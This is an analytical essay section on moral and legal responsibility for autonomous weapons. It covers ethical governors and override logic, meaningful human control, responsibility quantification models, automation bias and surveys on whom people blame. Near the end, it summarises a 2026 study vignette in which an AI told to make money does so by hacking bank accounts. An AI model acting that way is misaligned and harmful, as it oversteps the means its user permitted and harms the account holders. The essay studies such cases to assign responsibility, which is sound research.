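During the mission, an operator can override the governor. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason, but permitting an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who must each send a coded message. The software first shows the operator every prohibition that the attack would violate, and the operator has to check them off individually. It then reports the override to higher authorities and sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, Arkin and colleagues consider the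 robot an extension of the soldiers who overrode it rather than autonomous, and those soldiers must accept all the responsibility. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that human intervention can only prevent attacks.

In the design, an override simply reverses the governor's verdict:

| Governor's verdict | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapon cannot fire |
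| Do not fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | On | Weapon cannot fire |

Using one switch for two opposite purposes could be dangerous. Suppose an operator sees civilians near a convoy and turns the override on to stop the attack. The convoy then drives up to a cemetery, and the governor changes its verdict to "do not fire". The override is still on, so according to the table the weapon can now fire. The requirement for a second person should prevent this, but only if the software checks for one every time the verdict changes. It would be safer to have a separate stop button that always wins:

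(governor permits OR two people override) AND NOT stop

Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user. One test mission was based on video of an American helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb. Two died, and the crew were then told to kill the third, who was wounded. The advisor correctly displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded. The test showed that the right warnings appear on the screen, but Arkin and colleagues were still studying whether people who read them behave better.

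There is reason to doubt it. Most people accept software licenses without reading them, and an operator on a fortieth mission may treat the obligations the same way. Typing a name also makes someone accountable without making them guilty, just as signing a blank check for a weapon's future killings does. But unlike a blank check, the advisor tells the signer what the weapon will attack. An operator who has accepted the words "attack enemy convoys" cannot later claim surprise that the weapon attacked one.

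### Who answers for the taxi?

Suppose the bomb in the convoy scenario kills the driver of the parked taxi. The drone identified the convoy correctly, no prohibition applied, and the predicted harm was within the limit for a low-priority target. In a real mission, somebody would have been responsible for each choice that led to the death.

| Person | What they could control | What they could foresee |
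|---|---|---|
| Authors of the constraints | Which people and places the filter protects absolutely | That convoys would often pass civilian vehicles |
| Officer who set the certainty threshold | How sure the drone must be of its target | Mistaken identifications |
| Planner who chose the necessity level | How much harm an attack on a convoy could justify | That level 2 permits some civilian harm, while level 1 permits none |
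| Official who fixed the tolerated damage | What counts as "low" damage | That someone would eventually die within the limit |
| Supplier of the sensor | How well the drone sees | Conditions in which it would see badly |
| Commander who authorized the mission | Whether to send the drone, where, when and with which weapons | That a hospital and apartments nearby meant civilians on the road |
| Operator who could abort | This attack, if there was time | The taxi, if it appeared on the screen |

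Investigators can set aside the officer who chose the threshold and the supplier of the sensor, even if they did their jobs badly, because the drone did not misidentify the taxi. If it had mistaken the taxi for another truck in the convoy, investigators should have questioned them first.

The people who wrote the constraints probably did nothing wrong either. The law does not forbid every attack that might kill a civilian, so they had no reason to include a rule that would have protected the driver absolutely.

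The planner and the official together decided that a death like this was acceptable, but perhaps neither of them realized it. Each chose a number that looked reasonable, and the weapon combined the two. The planner may have chosen level 2 because it sounded unimportant, and the official may have been thinking of broken windows when they allowed "low" damage. In that case, nobody ever judged that stopping a small convoy was worth a taxi driver's life.

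The commander had the most control, because they could have sent the drone without bombs or kept it away from the hospital and the apartments. Their blame depends on whether they had checked the limits and had a good reason to attack there. Even if they did everything right, they are the natural person to explain the death to the driver's family.

The operator had the most direct control, but perhaps only for a moment. If the screen showed the taxi and there were 30 seconds to react, the operator shares responsibility for not stopping the attack. If the screen showed only that the governor had approved an attack on a convoy, it is hard to see what the operator did wrong.

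The table leaves out the engineer who made the search stop at the first acceptable weapon. The engineer could foresee that the drone would sometimes use a bomb where a missile might do, but the commander could not unless someone had told them. If a proper comparison would have favored the missile, much of the blame belongs to the engineer and whoever approved the design, but if it would have favored the bomb, there may be nobody to blame.

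A person's blame for a harm does not shrink because others are also to blame. If four campers carelessly leave a fire burning and it destroys a forest, each is more than a quarter to blame, and finding a fifth careless camper would not reduce the blame of the other four. Compensation, however, should be divided among them, since the forest's owner should be paid only once. An army therefore cannot conclude, just because many people were behind a filter, that each of them bears almost no blame.

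### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often say that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", meaning that people must keep enough control over a weapon to answer for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what this requires. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. Under this theory, the process that produces an action must respond to reasons, unlike a phobia, and must be the person's own, unlike one instilled by brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions that they call tracking and tracing.

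Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so it would behave differently if either were different. Their example of a failure is a program trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did well on its test photographs, but it was detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

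The governor's rule about cemeteries fails in a similar way, because it responds to the cemetery and not to the funeral. The convoy attack is less clear-cut. If the taxi had been a bus with forty passengers, the predicted harm would presumably have exceeded the limit, and the governor would have rejected the bomb. So the filter does track large differences in civilian harm. But suppose the commander would also want the drone to try a missile if that might save even one person. The search ends as soon as the bomb qualifies, so this reason has no effect on what the drone does.

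Tracking does not require that the system respond to the operator's reasons. It can respond to those of designers or legislators instead, so a filter can increase human control even when it blocks what the operator wants to do. The reasons may also be bad ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot follow the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They say that this weapon is under meaningful human control. This is right if the purpose of the concept is to identify who is responsible, because the commander plainly is. But it also means that a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be used unlawfully.

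Tracing requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding, which is harder than it sounds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them they know everything necessary, but there is still a responsibility gap. The taxi could easily be such a case. The engineer may know when the search stops but think that the commander should judge proportionality,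 while the commander knows who will have to answer for civilian deaths but thinks that the software minimizes them.

A filter with written rules makes this gap easier to close, because a commander can read the rules. But someone has to make them readable and train the commander to understand them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible. They doubt that commanders can meet this standard now. Before launching an autonomous drone, a general would have to consider its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether anyone could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well trained its operators are.

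As worded, the condition may also be too easy to satisfy. A junior analyst might fully understand the weapon and feel terrible about what it could do, but have no power to stop the mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the purpose of tracing is to have people able and motivated to prevent harm, so the person who understands the weapon should also have the authority to prevent its launch.

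### What the people are there to do

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person involved for three reasons. The person can catch mistakes that the machine would miss, be convicted if the attack is a crime, and ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, decides who dies.

A filter can help provide a fail-safe as long as its data are right, but it cannot do the other two jobs. The responsibility advisor is most useful in court, because it creates evidence of what the operator knew. It is much less useful as a fail-safe, since an operator who signed in the morning cannot catch a mistake in the afternoon unless they are still watching.

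The amount of human control these jobs require depends on the mission. The roboticist Noel Sharkey describes levels of control ranging from a human who selects every target, to a human who approves or vetoes a program's choices, to a program that attacks by itself. A veto may be enough for a system that shoots down incoming shells, because there is no time to ask for approval and nobody is inside the target. Letting a drone hunt convoys near a hospital by itself is much harder to defend, even with a filter, because nobody is in a position to notice that the situation has changed. The British military faced a similar problem with its Brimstone missile, which could search for its own targets within a marked area. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

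In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that people can do more of this work beforehand. Some weapons act too fast for anyone to follow, and others, such as submarine drones on long patrols, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write one with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would work through the weapon's likely decisions in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones.

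The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the legal framework, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records the weapon must keep. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behavior the commander has authorized. More senior commanders would have to understand the directives of the weapons under their command and accept ultimate responsibility.

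Devitt's proposal should satisfy the tracing condition better than the responsibility advisor does. The advisor shows an operator rules that other people have written. In Devitt's proposal, the person who signs has spent weeks learning what the rules do, and might well have watched the drone bomb a simulated taxi and asked why it hadn't tried a missile. Devitt holds that signing is not enough if the commander received only partial information, just as a patient's consent is invalid if the doctor left out the risks.

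Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. Wars are at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that it may be possible to restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for. This is possible for some missions, such as disabling a particular ship.

Better planning also would not give a commander's directive the authority that a patient's consent gives a doctor. Patients sign directives about their own bodies, while the commander's directive covers other people, including the taxi driver, who never agreed to it. The directive can still show that the commander thought carefully about the driver's life.

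### Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

Under a political conception of responsibility, we start with a task and decide who should have the duty to do it, rather than looking for individuals with the right knowledge and control, as we have so far. For example, a town may require homeowners to clear the snow from the sidewalks outside their houses. None of them caused the snow, but giving them the job is effective because they are the closest to it. For the sake of fairness, the town may also send someone to do the job for a homeowner who is 90.

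This approach gives each duty involving a filter to whoever can carry it out well without an unreasonable burden. The manufacturer should have to make the software compare weapons, because it can correct every drone at once. The defense ministry should have to justify the table of tolerated damage, because legislators can question a minister more easily than a planner. The state should compensate the taxi driver's family, because it chose to fight and can afford to pay. The operator should have to watch for taxis only if the screen shows them and the stop button works.

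Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, recommends a similar division, in which developers answer for the design limitations and biases they could foresee, operators for using the system appropriately in its context, commanders for authorizing it, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, warns that without a clear division, responsibility spreads out among designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes named roles for accountability and audits that use secret tests. Chateigner considers how such measures might have changed eight real cases from 1988 to 2025 and concludes that no single safeguard would be enough.

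Naming the people responsible is harder when several countries build a weapon together. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* raises this problem for AUKUS, Australia's defense partnership with Britain and the United States. If an Australian commander used an American filter with a British sensor, each government could believe that another had checked how the filter and sensor worked together.

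Such rules are already needed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, reports that autonomous weapons have killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and, in July 2026, three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. In an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the area that people select for such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law governs human decisions and that new rules must cover more than what any individual intended. But individual intent settles much of the case Kokhanovskyy describes, since someone who expects everything in an area to die is responsible for choosing the area. The law is harder to apply to the taxi, where perhaps nobody intended or even imagined the death.

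Blaming individuals often depends on the political conception, because many faults are failures to carry out a duty. It is hard to condemn the engineer for not telling the commander when the search stops if that was nobody's job, but the engineer is at fault if a rule required it. Assigning duties in advance therefore reduces the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame, without unfairly punishing people who did everything asked of them.

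But a ministry that has paid the driver's family may consider the matter closed, even if a planner knew about the taxi and didn't care.

### The person closest to the machine

Blame for a failure may not follow the official division of responsibility. In a highly automated system, it may fall on the nearest human operator, even if they had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers in a crash.

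Devitt describes the soldier in this position as a "cooked apple". Unlike a "bad apple", who knowingly breaks the rules, a cooked apple is sane and means well but has such a small role in the system that they no longer control it or understand what is happening. Devitt does not think such a soldier is responsible for the result.

A filter could easily leave an operator to blame for attacks they had little chance to stop. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, and each starts an attack once a minute. The operator has six seconds to look at each attack, decide whether the governor is right, and press stop if it isn't. Nearly all the attacks look fine, so the operator learns to trust the governor. When an attack kills a taxi driver, the log will accurately record that the operator accepted the obligation to attack convoys, had a working stop button and did not press it.

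The responsibility advisor could make this worse. In Arkin's full design, the people who write the rules must accept responsibility too, but the prototype's five steps collect only the operator's name. The operator is also the last to sign and the easiest to find. An army could reduce the danger by showing every responsible person's name on the final screen, beside the choice they made. The operator and the investigators would then see who had decided what "low" damage means.

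Limiting how many drones one person supervises would also help. An operator who cannot realistically stop an attack should not be given a stop button, because its main effect would be to make the operator someone to blame.

### The filter as an excuse

Filler thinks the greatest ethical danger of military AI is that commanders will treat a machine's output as "moral insulation". Because layers of calculation separate them from the killing, they can experience it as something the system certified rather than something they chose. Filler calls this a "moral car wash" and warns that senior leaders who plead a lack of knowledge or control can push accountability down to operators. A filter may therefore shift blame unfairly from generals to operators.

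Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, likewise warn that AI's appearance of precision and neutrality can mask moral disengagement. The governor's report that an attack "satisfied all constraints", for example, sounds like a moral verdict, but in the convoy scenario it means that no prohibition applied and that the taxi driver's possible death fell within a limit. If the screen instead displayed a plain warning that the attack may kill someone in a taxi and that the software has not checked whether a smaller weapon would work, a commander would find it harder to avoid responsibility.

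Better records alone would not solve this problem. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. (Traceability here is about records, unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing, which is about what people understand.) A perfect log of the attack on the convoy is useful evidence, but nobody is accountable until someone with authority reads it and demands an explanation.

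Filler wants armies to apply the standard that the US Navy applies to captains. If a crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship while the captain is asleep, the captain can still lose the command, because a captain is supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. By the same reasoning, a commander who cannot explain when a weapon is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. This standard is strict, but a navy can reasonably remove a captain who was only slightly at fault, because losing a command is much milder than prison. The same standard should not be used to decide criminal guilt.

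Filler goes too far in claiming that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and not from the technology. The claim is true of accountability, because an army can always decide who must explain an attack, but not of blame, because a weapon may do harm that even a careful institution could not have foreseen. Filler is right, though, that people can avoid AI and still be at fault. If a well-tested weapon would have spared the taxi and a commander chose a cruder one to avoid a difficult decision, the driver's family could fairly complain about that too.

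### Whether compliance is the right place to start

The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to the terms of the whole discussion. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz argued that ethics has disappeared from a military world organized around violence at machine speed. Schwarz's essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026) applies this concern to research on responsibility. Much of that research asks how to build responsible technology, which in practice usually means technology that complies with the law. Schwarz thinks people should instead start by asking whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

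Part of the argument is that an act can be lawful without being ethical. Another part concerns the word "responsibility", which comes from the Latin for pledging something in return. Being responsible means answering to someone, so it involves a relationship with the people the violence affects, as human beings and not as data points. An army can complete every step of the responsibility advisor without forming that relationship. The operator answers to the software, its reports go to the lawyers, and the taxi driver is counted only in an estimate of damage.

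The worked allocation has the same gap. It identifies who set each number behind the attack but assumes that a drone should be hunting low-priority convoys between a hospital and an apartment building. No setting in the filter corresponds to the decision to send it there. A government could divide responsibility for every later choice perfectly and still be wrong to have sent the drone, or to have bought a thousand of them because they made war seem cheap.

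Asking first whether autonomous weapons should be used at all would not make the questions about responsibility unnecessary. A country defending itself against an invasion may conclude that it has to use such weapons, and its commanders will then need to know who checks the search order and who can press stop. Schwarz calls work on these questions important. It is also much easier to fund and finish than an inquiry into whether the weapons will lead to more wars. The danger is that a defense ministry can commission a better filter and announce that it takes ethics seriously without asking whether it should use the drones at all.

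## How much do humans contribute, and whom do people blame?

An operator who supervises ten drones has final authority over every attack but may rarely use it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much such a person actually contributes. Their main example is an autonomous weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself but leaves the final decision to a human.

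### Measuring a person's share

Suppose you know everything the automation did, including how it classified the scene. If you can now predict with certainty whether the weapon will fire, the human adds nothing. If you are as unsure as before, the human decides everything. The ResQu model measures how much of the uncertainty remains:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome (attack or no attack), Y is the automation's verdict, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Douer and Meyer write H(Z/Y), where the slash means "given". Their general formula includes everything the automation sensed, inferred and selected, but they simplify it to the verdict alone for this kind of weapon.

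If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

Now take an invented operator whose filter permits half of all proposed attacks and blocks the rest. The operator reverses 5% of the verdicts, equally often in each direction. Attack and no attack are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the verdict faces much less uncertainty:

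H(Z | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. That may seem like a lot for someone who intervenes one time in twenty, but entropy rises steeply when an outcome stops being certain. The same calculation for other operators gives:

| Verdicts that the operator reverses | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
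| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The score of 0 in the last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. An operator who always does the opposite of the filter's verdict attacks everyone the filter is meant to protect, but still scores 0 because the verdict predicts the outcome perfectly.

### Why the share is not a share of the blame

Two operators who each reverse 5% of the filter's verdicts both score 0.29, even if one watches the screen closely and corrects the filter's mistakes while the other rolls a twenty-sided die before each attack and reverses the verdict whenever it lands on 1. This is not an error in Douer and Meyer's model, because they say they are measuring causal responsibility, the sense in which the guard dog was responsible for the cyclist's wound. But it does mean that a score of 0.29 is not 29% of the blame.

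The low scores are even harder to interpret. An operator whose stop button is broken and one who sleeps through the shift with a working button both score 0, though only the second is negligent.

Investigators would benefit from comparing the actual operator's score with that of a perfectly rational operator. Douer and Meyer can calculate the rational operator's share from how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other things. If that share is 0.5 and the actual operator's is 0, investigators should ask why. If both are 0, the army has given the operator a job in which they can make no difference.

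Douer and Meyer also describe an older measure, the counterfactual pivotality model, which gives each person a share of 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made that person's action decisive. If a committee votes 11–0, five other members would have to switch before any one member's vote was decisive, so each member's share is 1/6. An operator who could have stopped the attack on the taxi was already decisive, so N is 0 and the share is 1, even if the operator never intervenes. In Arkin's design for a two-person override, both people have a share of 1.

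Douer and Meyer set this measure aside because it covers only a known set of actions with a known result, whereas engineers designing a weapon need an average over many uncertain future events. That is a good reason for an engineer, but the taxi driver's family want to know about one attack, and the ResQu share cannot be calculated for a single event. The ResQu share also assumes that the operator's behavior stays the same over time, which is doubtful for someone who is tired or has started to trust the machine.

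Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore offer two further measures for single events. One concerns what the operator believed. It is 0 if the operator ended up believing exactly what the machine's information suggested, 1 if they believed exactly what their own observations suggested, and 0.5 if both sources suggested the same thing. The other measures how reasonable the operator's action was, given what they knew:

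reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

The best available action scores 1. If firing was worth one unit less than holding fire, firing scores about 0.37. This score is closer to what an investigator needs, because it depends on what a sensible person would have done. But somebody has to choose the units, and the formula cannot resolve a disagreement about how bad it is to kill a taxi driver. If they count the same loss as two units, the score falls to about 0.14.

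### What operators contribute and what they feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared calculated shares with the behavior of 60 students. (One formula in that paper has a misprint: the numerator should be H(X,Y) − H(Y), not H(X,Y) − H(X).)

Each student played a factory inspector who had to use the length of a rectangle to decide whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Half the students had an easier version of the task, so they were better at it without help. Every student worked with two machines, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly, for 100 trials each. The first 50 trials were for practice.

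Afterward, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares these ratings with the share a rational inspector would have had and the share calculated from what the students did.

| Student's own ability | Machine | Rational share | Actual share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
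| Higher | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The four situations rank in the same order on all three measures. The model's predictions were quite close except in the second row, where the weaker students should have left nearly everything to the better machine. Instead, they overestimated themselves, contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and did worse than the machine would have done alone.

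A larger human share is an improvement only if the person has information that the machine lacks. The weaker students had more influence than a rational inspector would have had, and the factory would have been better off if they had simply copied the colored square. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep human control meaningful by increasing the human's share.

In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder task used two machines that were equally good at telling items apart, but one flagged items far more readily. It caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones. The students' rational share rose from 12% with the ordinary machine to 73% with the more cautious one, and their actual share rose from 43% to 85%. So an operator may end up making most of the decisions because a filter is too cautious, even if the filter is better than the operator at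 telling targets from non-targets. Arkin and colleagues could avoid this by leaving out overrides that permit attacks, as they suggested, but then nobody could correct the filter when it wrongly blocked the defense of a hospital.

Across both experiments, the rational and actual shares had an impressive correlation of 0.98, but it comes from six averages. A high correlation also shows only that the shares rise and fall together. They can still be far apart, as in the second row, where they differ by 34 percentage points.

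The students' sense of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. If soldiers are similar, an operator who has heard that a filter is excellent may feel less responsible for its attacks, even if they have often overruled it. The students were judging rectangles for small prizes, though, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about combat.

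### Trusting the filter too much

The weaker students trusted the machine too little, but critics of autonomous weapons mostly worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and its human operators let the attack go ahead. The US Defense Science Board later noted that Patriot operators had learned to trust the system's software. In the model's terms, the operators contributed very little, although the decision was formally theirs.

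Experience with AI may affect whether people rely on it too little or too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to take the advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, though this leveled off among people who knew the most. A short course on a filter could therefore leave an army's operators knowing just enough to rely on it too much.

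People may defer to machines on moral questions too. *Robots in the moral loop* describes laboratory studies in which brief encounters with robots changed people's moral decisions and people sometimes trusted an AI's moral recommendations as much as a human's. A filter's approval could similarly influence an operator who has doubts about an attack.

An operator who ignores a filter is not always careless. Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorized deals in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. Its chief executive resigned over the loss. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning, since many warning systems mostly produce false alarms. Staff in intensive care units hear so many false alarms that they stop reacting to them. If a filter has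 wrongly blocked 50 attacks in a row, an operator who wrongly overrides the 51st block has made a mistake most people would make. Much of the blame then belongs to whoever left the filter in that condition.

The ResQu model treats an operator who must approve each attack the same as one who can only veto it, because a rational person would make the same decisions in either role. This doesn't account for distracted operators. If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one that only a veto can stop will.

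### Whom people blame when a weapon kills

Arkin's project for the Army began with an opinion survey, which Moshkina and Arkin report in detail in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They analyzed 430 responses collected online in 2007. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 had none of these. The survey asked who would be responsible if a soldier, a robot under a soldier's control or an autonomous robot made a lethal error. The table shows how many respondents held each party "significantly" or "very significantly" responsible.

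| | Soldier's error | Controlled robot's error | Autonomous robot's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | (not an option) |
| Higher-level military | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| The robot's designer | (not an option) | about 40% | 71% |
| The robot itself | (not an option) | 18% | 41% |

When the soldier was no longer involved, respondents assigned more responsibility to everyone else, with the largest increase for the designer. They thought someone would still be responsible if the robot was autonomous.

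Some groups may have blamed their own members less. For the autonomous robot's error, 46% of policymakers blamed politicians, compared with 61% of the general public. Military respondents were the least likely to blame higher-level officers. Roboticists, however, blamed designers about as often as everyone else did. Moshkina and Arkin warn that the respondents chose to take part and do not represent the public, so small differences between groups are weak evidence.

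*AI in the Sky* (2019), by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike might kill a child, but canceling it might allow a terrorist attack. Some participants read that a human drone pilot had to decide, and others that an AI or an autonomous drone did. Of those who read about the AI, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about it, compared with about half of those who read about the drone. Among participants who were willing to judge the agent, more than 80% said it should launch the missile, whether it was a human or a machine.

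However, people blamed the human pilot more for canceling the strike than for launching it. They did not treat the machines this way. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, whose approval helps justify the launch, and are less ready to see a machine that way. Malle and Scheutz (2021) also conclude in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that people apply the same norms to human and artificial agents when asked how they should decide. But people may not excuse both for the same reasons. The excuse of "following approved rules" may work less well for an army's drone than for a soldier.

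*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment based on Sparrow's story of an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) were given a version in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. The pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

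Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the general sent an AI or a human pilot. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but still gave it an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, although in Japan the average was not clearly different from the midpoint. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. Kneer and Christen report in a 2023 draft that, for the three countries combined, the AI's rating was 0.89 standard deviations lower than the human pilot's, and the general's was 0.65 standard deviations higher with the AI. The average of the pilot's and the general's ratings was nearly the same in both cases.

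A general who uses an AI pilot gets more blame than one who sends a human pilot, but less than the human pilot would have. So no human in the AI version is as responsible in people's eyes as Woods was. An ambitious general might prefer the human pilot, while an army that wanted to keep all its people out of trouble might prefer the AI.

Kneer and Christen's participants could assign responsibility to only two candidates, neither of which was the designer. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 71% held the designer responsible for an autonomous robot's error. Some of Kneer and Christen's participants may have given EMEX2 a high rating because they could not blame the people who built it.

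### Experiments from 2026

Newer studies suggest that how people assign blame depends on whom they are allowed to choose. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed as an option. It relates the resulting "blame leakage" to the moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on the nearest operator. It also cites an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Whom a person blames is therefore a poor guide to who they think should compensate the taxi driver's family.

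People can blame an AI heavily and still hold the humans who work with it more responsible than they would if those humans worked with other people. In the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame. They also rated it better able to foresee the harm, at 67.9 on average against 38.1 for the user. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a human more responsible for a bad outcome if the human's teammate is an AI than if it is another human. These results are compatible because the first compares an AI with its user, while the second compares humans who have AI teammates with humans who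 have human ones. Kneer and Christen's general fits the second pattern.

None of these studies varied whether the weapon had an ethical filter. The closest is *Don't blame me* (2026), in which 274 people monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. A support system could restrict which of six actions they could take, sometimes wrongly. The restriction did not change how responsible participants thought the AI or its developer was. This result may not apply to ethical filters, because they restrict the weapon rather than the human overseer.

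Researchers could easily test this directly by telling Kneer and Christen's story in three versions, in which the aircraft has no filter, has a filter that fails to recognize the surrender, or has a filter that the general has switched off. People might blame the general less in the second version because installing a filter seems careful. They might also blame the machine more because they expect a weapon with an "ethical governor" to know better. Existing studies don't show which effect would be larger.

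### Why blaming a machine does not make it guilty

Kneer and Christen show that people assign moral responsibility to an AI pilot, but this finding does not establish that the pilot deserves it. Whether it does depends on what the pilot is like, including whether it can understand and respond to moral reasons.

The participants could easily be wrong about that. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may imagine malicious intentions in the machine, or may talk as if it had a mind because this is a convenient way to explain its behavior. The story also described EMEX2 as able to make its own decisions. Someone who learned that the aircraft followed a fixed list of rules might give it a much lower rating.

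The results do refute Sparrow's claim that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot, since most of these participants apparently did not. No survey can refute his separate argument that nobody could justly blame the machine. His critics likewise cannot close the responsibility gap by showing that people blame the general, because that blame does not prove that the general is guilty.

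Some philosophers think that blame is partly a social practice, and that what people are willing to blame therefore has some bearing on who is responsible. This is a more serious reason to care about the surveys. But even on this view, people can withdraw blame when they learn more. They stop blaming a driver when they learn that she had a stroke at the wheel, and they could reasonably stop blaming a drone when they learn that it doesn't understand what surrender means.

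In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) goes further, arguing that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishment when a robot causes harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. Kraaijeveld compares this desire to an implicit bias, which people should take responsibility for and not simply act on. But if the desire is so unreliable, it is hard to see why we should trust it when the accused is human. The narrower conclusion is still sound: wanting somebody to blame after the landslide is understandable, but it is not evidence against the commander.

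The surveys are much better evidence about what an army could get away with. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes the concern that AI systems may become "responsibility shields" by absorbing blame that belongs to people, so that those people never have to answer for what they did. One experiment used the line "fully capable of taking its own decisions", and a defense ministry could use the same words in a press release after a massacre.

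## What do current law and state policy require?

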